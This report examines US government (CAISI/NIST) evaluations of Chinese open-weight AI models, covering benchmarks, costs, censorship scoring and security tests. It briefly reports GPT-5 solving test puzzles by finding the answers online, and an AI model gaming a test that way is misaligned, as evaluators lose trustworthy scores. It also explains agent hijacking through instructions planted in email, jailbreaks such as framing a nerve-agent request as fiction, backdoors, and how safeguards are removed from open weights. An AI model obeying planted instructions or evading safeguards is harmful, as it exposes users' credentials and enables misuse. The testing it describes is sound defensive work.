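# Public US government evaluation of Chinese open-weight AI models

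## Who tests Chinese models for the US government, and under what orders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office that tests commercial AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Since September 2025, CAISI has published assessments of models from three Chinese developers, which are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models). US agencies call these PRC models, after the People's Republic of China. The assessments cover how capable the models are and how easily someone can misuse them. The early ones also cover how closely the models' answers follow the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) line.

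Anyone can read CAISI's published assessments, including the developers and the Chinese government. CAISI's standing instructions allow it to publish its assessments or keep them within the US government. In June 2026 it received an order to stop publishing, but new assessments began appearing in July.

### Testing a model without asking its developer

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to text. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private and lets people use the model only through its own service. For example, Z.ai's download page for the open-weight model *GLM-5.3*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a description of the model, a comparison of its scores with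 those of rivals, and the commands for running it on one's own machines.

CAISI can use such a page like anyone else. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes how staff loaded the model onto cloud-based graphics processors and applied DeepSeek's recommended settings. They then repeated a science test for which DeepSeek had reported a score, to check that their copy was running properly. The procedure doesn't require DeepSeek's help, and DeepSeek has no technical means of preventing it.

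Closed models are harder to test against the developer's wishes. The tester has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch the traffic, change the model or close the account. CAISI avoids this problem with American companies through voluntary agreements. Kimi K3 was available for a few days in July 2026 before its weights were due. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

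### Benchmarks, attacks and safeguards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. CAISI built one called CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking puzzles on a platform that Arizona State University developed. A model's score is the share of puzzles it solves. The tasks and answers in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, so the model may be tested on tasks it was trained on. A held-out benchmark avoids this because the tester keeps the tasks private. CAISI also built PortBench, a held-out benchmark in which the model receives a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. Because CAISI has not made the tasks public, outsiders cannot rerun the test.

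Two kinds of attack come up repeatedly in the assessments. In the first, jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that a model complies with something it has learned to refuse. For instance, a model might refuse a plain request for help making a nerve agent but answer when the user presents the same request as a scene in a thriller.

An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, such as by reading mail or running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent, and so harm its user, by planting instructions in the data it reads. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox and one message tells it to forward the user's passwords to an outside address, a hijacked agent will forward them. In CAISI's simulated tests, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the harmful acts included sending phishing emails,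 running malware and stealing login credentials.

Developers defend against misuse at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, such as refusing to write ransomware. System-level safeguards are filters that the operator runs around the model, such as a separate program that blocks questions about ransomware before they reach the model. The difference matters when comparing American and Chinese models. The public gets American closed models with system-level safeguards on, but NIST reported that the evaluators used them with those safeguards off for the Kimi K3 tests, to measure the most the models could do.

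A downloaded open-weight model comes with only the safeguards built into the model itself. Whoever runs it decides whether to add filters, and can also retrain it until it stops refusing requests. CAISI acknowledged in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that a person who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaking prompts. A jailbreaking score is therefore much more informative about the version that a business or ordinary user is likely to run than about what a skilled attacker could obtain from a private copy.

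### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in NIST. The institute drafted guidelines for developers and tested models before their release, once jointly with its British counterpart. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members came from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The office was therefore working with security agencies before it published anything about China.

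*ICYMI* (2025), a Department of Commerce press mailing dated 3 June 2025, carried Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that he would turn the institute into CAISI. He presented this as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The change removed "safety" from the institute's name and added "standards" and "innovation".

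Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw less of a break. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The record mostly supports his view, since the office stayed in NIST and kept testing models, and its taskforce grew to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

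Its leadership has been less steady. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with strategic competition with China, described the changes in a letter of 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI researcher Collin Burns lost the post of director in April 2026, four days after starting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Khanna was writing as a critic of the administration, but these names and dates do not depend on his view of the causes. Three of the six assessments of Chinese models came out in July or later.

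The office's latest name change came from an executive order on terminology and had nothing to do with its work. President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In December, Giella found that some agencies still used "AI" (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

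NIST has since renamed the office on its website. The current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". All six assessments of Chinese models predate the order and carry the name CAISI.

### What the office is supposed to do

The list of duties first appeared in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It makes CAISI the main point of contact in government for companies that want their AI systems tested, and gives it a part in writing voluntary standards and in opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. Three of the duties concern evaluation:

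- CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.
- It assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI.
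- It looks for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A coding model with a backdoor might add a security flaw to its code when a user mentions a certain company, but write sound code for everyone else. Foreign influence is broader and includes a model repeating a government's account of events to users who have no reason to expect it.

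"Unclassified" means that no security clearance is needed to see the work, but an agency can still choose not to release it. The word appears only in the first of the three duties, alongside the voluntary agreements with developers. The other two, which cover adversary systems, are not limited to unclassified work, and none of the three contains the word "publish". A separate item directs CAISI to coordinate with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, among others, both in developing methods and in carrying out evaluations. As written, the mandate allows CAISI to test a Chinese model and either publish the results or share them only with other agencies.

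### "As appropriate"

The instruction to publish came seven weeks later in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of policies for federal agencies to carry out. The plan directs the Department of Commerce, through CAISI, to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of frontier models" (the most advanced models of their time) from the PRC. The evaluations are to test the models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

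The instruction appears under "Recommended Policy Actions" in a passage on free speech, which helps to explain its subject. The same passage proposes removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and stopping the government from buying language models with what the plan calls ideological bias. The plan covers security testing separately. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, CAISI is to carry out national security evaluations together with the security agencies and research institutions. The only instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models by name thus concerns the political content of the models' answers. CAISI's publications on hacking ability, cost and the size of the American lead rest on the broader duties of June 2025, which do not mention publication.

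The phrase "as appropriate" leaves very wide discretion. It applies only to "publish", so the research is expected in any case, but publication depends on someone's judgement. The sentence doesn't specify whose. Commerce has the lead, so the secretary or the head of CAISI would be the natural people to decide, but the wording doesn't prevent the White House from deciding for them. There is also no deadline and no test of what counts as appropriate, such as a risk to security or the interests of users. An official could cite the sentence to justify either publishing everything or holding back a particular report.

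Officials and critics have both treated the plan's sentence on evaluations as firmer than it is. When CAISI released its first evaluation, of DeepSeek's models, NIST announced that the plan "directs CAISI to conduct research and publish evaluations" of PRC frontier models, omitting both the condition "as appropriate" and the restriction to censorship. Khanna quoted the sentence in his letter with "as appropriate" included, but still described it as an explicit direction and objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship.

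Judged by the plan's wording alone, Khanna's complaint is stronger about testing than about publishing. CAISI could claim to be following the plan if it kept measuring censorship without publishing the results, but not if it stopped measuring. Khanna seems to have seen this, because one of his questions to Lutnick was whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all. The wording also puts some limit on withholding results, because a policy of never publishing would make the word "publish" meaningless. But the plan is a statement of presidential policy, and the White House that issued it can read it narrowly or replace it.

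### The published assessments

CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026.

| Published | Models | Developer | Description in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Evaluation |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Evaluation |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Evaluation |
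| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Assessment |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Preliminary assessment of cyber capabilities, with the UK AI Security Institute |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Assessment of cyber capabilities |

The date for GLM-5.3 comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests of the model.

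CAISI has usually published its evaluations about a month after a model's release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* came out 36 days after the model. The interval was 31 days for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, according to NIST's list of the office's publications. For Kimi K3 it was a week. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, nine days before any of the assessment became public. That assessment was the first to appear after the June order to stop publishing.

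## The September 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI published its first assessment of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It issued a press release with the main results and a 69-page full report (Mireles, 2025, *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*). NIST announced that, overall, DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

### The models and the machines

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, which made the company widely known in January 2025, R1-0528, an update from May, and V3.1, released in August. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the other six covered security and political censorship. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built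 others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own systems instead of sending questions to DeepSeek's service, as Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). The results therefore apply to the model that anyone can download, not to DeepSeek's phone app or website, where the company can add its own filters.

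CAISI could not do the same with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, which are closed models. It had to use them as commercial services, which may have had filters that DeepSeek's bare weights lacked. Such filters would hardly affect a mathematics test, but they could greatly affect a jailbreaking test. Of the American models, only gpt-oss allows a comparison on equal terms.

The uneven comparison matches what users receive, since a downloaded copy of V3.1 comes with no filters and paid access to GPT-5 includes whatever safeguards OpenAI runs around it. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference in security comes from the models' training.

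Eric Hartford, a developer who makes versions of open models that don't refuse requests, objected to the private benchmarks. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argued that results nobody can reproduce are advocacy. He is right that outsiders can't check a score on a secret test, but secrecy keeps the tasks out of models' training data, and much of the comparison doesn't depend on secret tasks. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, are both public, as are DeepSeek's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests in the two fields where CAISI found the largest gaps.

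### How far behind DeepSeek was

NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST published scores for eight of the benchmarks. Each score is the percentage of tasks that the model solved.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
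|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Exam questions in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
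| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

"Over 20% more" is a ratio, not a difference in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 12 points higher than V3.1, so it solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1. Press accounts therefore gave very different impressions of the same results. For instance, iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* put the gap at up to 80%.

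The "best U.S. model" also seems to change from one benchmark to the next. GPT-5 solved only 15% more bugs than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified, so NIST's figure for that benchmark holds for Opus 4 but not for GPT-5. Taking the highest American score each time favours the U.S., because it compares one DeepSeek model with the best of several American ones.

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks in the table, but V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three and higher than gpt-oss on six, with gpt-oss ahead only in hacking. On these scores, a business that wanted an open-weight model for programming or science had good reason to choose DeepSeek's.

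In a separate review of test transcripts, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if CAISI counted those cases in GPT-5's score, and all three fell within a single run of the 40 puzzles, they would account for only 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

A model's score also depends on the tester's set-up, such as the tools it gives the model and how much text it lets the model produce. CAISI noticed that developers' own scores tended to be higher than independent ones, particularly in software engineering, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI attributed this partly to differences in set-up. Another tester could reasonably choose a different set-up from CAISI's and get a somewhat larger or smaller gap.

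### Price per token and cost per task

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks, even though DeepSeek's list prices were low. The American model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a page on a leaderboard at Princeton University, gives V3.1's price as $0.60 per million tokens that the model reads and $1.70 per million that it writes. A buyer wants finished tasks, though, and their cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

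cost per solved task = (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose V3.1 reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 in each attempt at a programming task. Reading costs 30 cents and writing costs 8.5 cents, so each attempt costs 38.5 cents. If half of the attempts succeed, each solved task costs 77 cents. Suppose a rival charges 50% more per token but needs only 40% as many tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt then costs about 23 cents and each solved task costs 38.5 cents, half as much as with V3.1.

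Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of an evaluation. On the Princeton leaderboard, V3.1 solved 20% of the tasks in the CORE-Bench Hard test, at a total cost of $12.55. The cost per solved task was therefore five times the average cost per attempt.

According to iHLS, CAISI controlled for success rate by comparing two models that performed about equally well, regardless of size. The 35% cost difference therefore comes mainly from the price and number of tokens. Ticong attributed DeepSeek's higher cost to retries and extra passes through the work.

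Hartford said that CAISI had "allegedly" found a higher cost per token and objected that it had provided no methodology. But CAISI compared the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which can be higher even when each token is cheaper. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also explained how it had chosen the two models and acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect.

NIST headed this finding with the claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the number comes from only one pair of models. It doesn't show that GPT-5 or Opus 4 was cheaper than V3.1, and it applies only to the prices that CAISI used. Cryptopolitan's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* (2025) objected that CAISI had relied on the prices of online services, that people can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that DeepSeek had since cut its prices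 by more than half.

The price cut alone could reverse the result. If a task cost $1.00 with V3.1 and 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, halving DeepSeek's price would cut its cost to 50 cents, making GPT-5-mini 30% more expensive. Running the model privately removes the service price but adds the cost of hardware, which is only worth paying if there is enough work to keep the machines busy. In May 2026, NIST published a new cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose results favoured DeepSeek.

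Ticong reported an average response time of 1.7 seconds for DeepSeek and 1.2 seconds for the leading American models. An open-weight model's speed depends on the machines that run it, so another host could get a different response time from the same weights.

### The hijacking tests

NIST had described the general method of a hijacking test in an earlier post, about tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It has four simulated settings, which are an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. A test of this kind works as follows:

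1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising a user's messages, and a set of simulated tools for doing it.
2. The tester hides a harmful instruction in something that the agent will read along the way, such as one of the messages.
3. The agent does the job while the software records which tools it uses.
4. The tester checks whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction, and repeats the test with other jobs and other instructions.

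The score is the share of attempts in which the hijacking worked. Nobody outside the simulation receives the phishing emails or loses a password.

R1-0528 resisted hijacking best of the three DeepSeek models, but it was still 12 times as likely on average as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The newer V3.1 was more capable but less secure. In one set of tests, agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while those running on the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

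The percentages are more useful than the twelvefold ratio for deciding whether to use an agent. An attacker can try repeatedly, for example by sending many emails to the same inbox. If each attempt has a separate 37% chance of success, five attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 4% per attempt, the attacker needs 57 attempts to reach the same 90%. The American models were therefore much harder to hijack in these tests, but a company that let one of them handle passwords and mail from strangers would still need other protection.

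None of Hartford's objections deals with the hijacking results directly. He came closest when he wrote that a person who runs the weights locally has "zero data transmission". That is true of a model that only answers questions, but an agent has tools for sending messages and opening web pages. A hijacked agent can use them to send data to an attacker, even if the model runs on the user's own computer and DeepSeek receives nothing.

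### The jailbreaking tests

To test jailbreaking, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests, such as for help with phishing and malware, with jailbreaking prompts that were already public, and counted how often each model complied. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Ticong gave slightly different figures, with DeepSeek's models producing detailed answers in 95% to 100% of tests and American models in 5% to 12%. An average of 94% falls below DeepSeek's range, so the two sets of figures must come from different parts of the tests, but both show a gap of about the same size.

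A compliance rate doesn't measure how much the answers would help a criminal. A model can agree to write malware and then produce a program that doesn't work. V3.1 scored lower on hacking tasks than every American model in the table.

### Is the weakness Chinese?

Hartford argued that CAISI had found a general weakness of open models and presented it as a Chinese one. He complained that it had not compared DeepSeek's models with other open models, such as Llama from the American company Meta or those from the French company Mistral. He was wrong that CAISI had left out other open models in general, because it tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

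NIST's press release doesn't give a separate jailbreaking score for gpt-oss. If the combined figure of 8% is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every time. Ticong's range suggests that the true figure was 12% or less. So if gpt-oss was part of the average, open weights alone can't explain why R1-0528 complied with 94%. If CAISI left gpt-oss out, the test compared DeepSeek's bare weights only with commercial services, and Hartford's objection is strong.

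Hartford also described gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gave no figures. He could be right about other techniques, since a model that resists one common jailbreak may be vulnerable to another. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested gpt-oss and open models from Google, Microsoft and Meta with requests that included asking how to make explosives. It concluded that open models' safeguards fell short. American open-weight models can therefore have weak safeguards too, though this evidence doesn't show that they are as weak as DeepSeek's.

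CAISI could have included more open models without much difficulty. By early 2025, Cisco researchers had already tested R1 alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 and several closed American models, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models, including V3.1, Llama 3.3, the smaller version of gpt-oss and models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral. Such a comparison can separate the effect of open weights from that of a particular developer's training.

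Chinese developers have also produced models with stronger safeguards. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 into DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. In July 2026, NIST reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Hartford attributed the DeepSeek result to the company having spent less on safety training. This explanation fits the evidence better than nationality or open weights, but it also means CAISI had found a real shortcoming in DeepSeek's products.

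### Downloads and use

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The starting point was low, because R1 came out that same month and few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another may download it every time it sets up a new machine.

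Other figures on the popularity of DeepSeek's open-weight models were mixed. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. However, gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, based on NIST's December 2025 report that Kimi K2 Thinking had reached 10% of R1's first-month downloads and less than 5% of gpt-oss's.

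CAISI also counted modified versions, which other developers make by training a published model further. On sites such as Hugging Face, modified Chinese models outnumbered those from the leading American companies, according to iHLS. This count may matter more for security than the number of downloads, because a modified model can inherit weak safeguards from the original without having DeepSeek in its name.

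### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's app and weights carry different risks. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without sending anything to DeepSeek. A business can also rent the model from an American host. Hartford accused NIST of deliberately conflating using the app with using the weights, by counting downloads of the weights while warning of risks to national security.

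For months, American politicians had been treating the risks of DeepSeek's app and the risks of its model as one problem. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) presented DeepSeek as a threat to national security, partly because the app sends users' data to China and partly because the model censors its answers. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 1 August 2025, the Office of Senator Young (2025) raised concerns about China's open models alongside a leak from one of DeepSeek's databases. The security company Wiz had found more than a million lines of records in the database, including users' chats and secret keys. The leak was serious for people who used DeepSeek's service but didn't affect anyone running the weights elsewhere. Several governments had distinguished between the app and the model more carefully. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea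 restricted the app on government devices because of how it handled data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

CAISI ran the weights itself, so its tests don't support the charge that it confused the app with the weights. The weaknesses it measured are present wherever someone runs the weights without further protection. A business that rents V3.1 from an American host keeps its data away from China but still gets a model that is easy to hijack. Hartford's criticism applies better to how NIST presented the results. The press release refers to risks from "DeepSeek models" without explaining that CAISI had not tested the app, and a reader who had followed the earlier warnings could easily have taken the report as confirming them.

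Hartford also stressed that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights, in response to online claims that the weights were compromised. CAISI's published findings don't support those claims. But he went too far in suggesting that readers could settle the matter by running the model and watching for network traffic. That would reveal a program that secretly sends data to China, but not a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code in response to a certain trigger, because such a model sends nothing while it runs. CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors, but none of the main results it announced comes from a search for them.

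In June 2025, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman objected to "slander and smear" after a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). He said this three months before CAISI's report, in response to a claim about the company's conduct. Outsiders have little means of checking an anonymous official's claim, so a government may only be able to deny it. CAISI's results are easier to challenge because a Chinese laboratory can download the same weights, apply public jailbreaking prompts and publish its own compliance rates.

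### "Dangerous and shortsighted"

Near the top of the press release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were more cautious, writing that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, and describing their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review.

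The claim of dominance is fair for GPT-5 in hacking but not for American AI in general, since V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight model on most of the benchmarks in the table. Generalizing from DeepSeek to "foreign AI" is even less justified, because CAISI tested three DeepSeek models but none from other Chinese developers or from other foreign countries, such as France or South Korea.

The data give some support to the word "dangerous." A company that gives a DeepSeek agent access to its mail and passwords takes a much greater risk than it would with GPT-5, and Lutnick could reasonably warn it against doing so. But the danger depends on the use. A company that has V3.1 sort its own archived documents, with no access to the internet or to outsiders' messages, faces little risk from hijacking.

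"Shortsighted" is a judgement about the future, and none of the 19 benchmarks measured the long-term effects of depending on a foreign supplier. The usual worry about dependence is that the supplier will raise prices, change the product or cut off access. DeepSeek can't do any of this to a copy of V3.1 that a company has already downloaded, although the company would still depend on DeepSeek for newer versions. An argument about dependence would also have to consider China's influence over what the models tell users. In its censorship tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

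Others generalised similarly from the report. Axios carried a reaction from Congress that treated the DeepSeek finding as confirmation that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI staff later described the hijacking result more narrowly, writing in a NIST post on agent security that the evaluation had shown DeepSeek's models to be more vulnerable than leading American ones. They did not extend the claim to Chinese or foreign models as a whole.

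## Tests for censorship, and their disappearance from the reports

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many party narratives as American ones. It had to design the test itself because no standard test for political censorship existed, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese, and the models answered in their own words. In December 2025, it published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking from an expanded version of the test. Its next evaluation, in May 2026, included no censorship results.

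### Questions, flags and scores

The State Department may have been one of the federal agencies that NIST credits with helping to build the private benchmarks. Its officials were working with the Commerce Department to ask Chinese models standard lists of questions in both languages and score the answers, according to a memo that Reuters reviewed (The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*). But the story doesn't connect those lists with CAISI's 190 questions, and neither account identifies who wrote the questions.

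To score free-form answers, CAISI used what it calls narrative flags, which mark the party's claims on the subject of a question. In the Kimi evaluation, which followed the method of the DeepSeek report, NIST defined the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question:

score = average over all questions of (talking points the answer aligns with ÷ talking points flagged for the question)

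If a question about Taiwan has four flagged talking points and the model's answer repeats one, the model scores 25% on that question. If its answers to three other questions repeat none, its average over the four questions is 6.25%.

The share of answers that contain propaganda can therefore differ from the score. A model scores 25% if it includes one of four talking points in every answer, or all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest.

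NIST presented the score as a measure of censorship, but the definition covers only talking points. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings repeats no talking points about them. Unless one of the flags covers refusals, the model would score zero on that question and look uncensored.

Counting talking points is still useful, because a model that repeats them can pass a test that counts only refusals. Some developers have retrained DeepSeek's R1 to stop refusing political questions, but the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, found that an "uncensored" version still claimed that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times".

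### DeepSeek in two languages

The fourfold figure covers DeepSeek's models as a group. Ticong gave separate figures for V3.1, which aligned with misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. That is about double the American rate in English and at least four times the rate in Chinese. V3.1 repeated the party's narratives in both languages, but more than twice as often in Chinese, although iHLS described DeepSeek's behaviour as consistent across the two.

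On these figures, V3.1 repeated about 5% of the flagged claims in English, and the American models repeated between 2% and 3%. These rates are low, so the difference, though real, is small for an English-speaking user who rarely asks about Chinese politics.

NIST described the narratives in the September report as "inaccurate and misleading", so somebody had to judge which of the party's claims were false. This is easy for some claims, such as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989. It is harder when the party promotes claims that are true, such as that China's economy has grown quickly since the 1980s. A model that repeats a true claim may still mislead by leaving out relevant facts, but people will disagree about when that happens. NIST's December definition refers only to "talking points", without the words "inaccurate and misleading".

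### Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, according to NIST, though CAISI found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench tasks, compared with V3.1's 36.7%, but they tied at 40% on Cybench. In one mathematics competition, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. A month after its release, few people had downloaded it compared with R1 or gpt-oss at the same age.

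CAISI added Spanish and Arabic to the English and Chinese versions of its censorship test. Kimi's answers aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and NIST described the model as "minimally censored" in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, its score roughly matched that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The chart also covered R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5, the only American model.

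NIST warned against comparing Kimi's censorship score of 26% in Chinese with V3.1's 12%, because CAISI had expanded both the questions and the flags since September. Either change can move a score without any change in the model. If CAISI doubled the flags on the Taiwan question from four to eight, and the same answer still matched only one, the score for that question would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Adding questions on subjects where the party's line is stricter would raise the average. Only scores from the same version of the test are comparable, and the December chart does not include V3.1.

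Other data support the ranking of R1-0528. The non-profit SpeechMap.ai tests how models respond to politically sensitive questions. According to the China Media Project, SpeechMap.ai's results showed that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released by June 2025. It often gave the kind of standard government wording found in state media.

### What the scores can show

A higher score shows that a model repeats more of the party's claims than another when both answer the same questions, but not why. Hartford argued that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this is not a security vulnerability. There is evidence for his first claim even in American models. A study in *Nature* found signs that Chinese state media had entered the training data of AI models and could influence their answers about China, and researchers found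 that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

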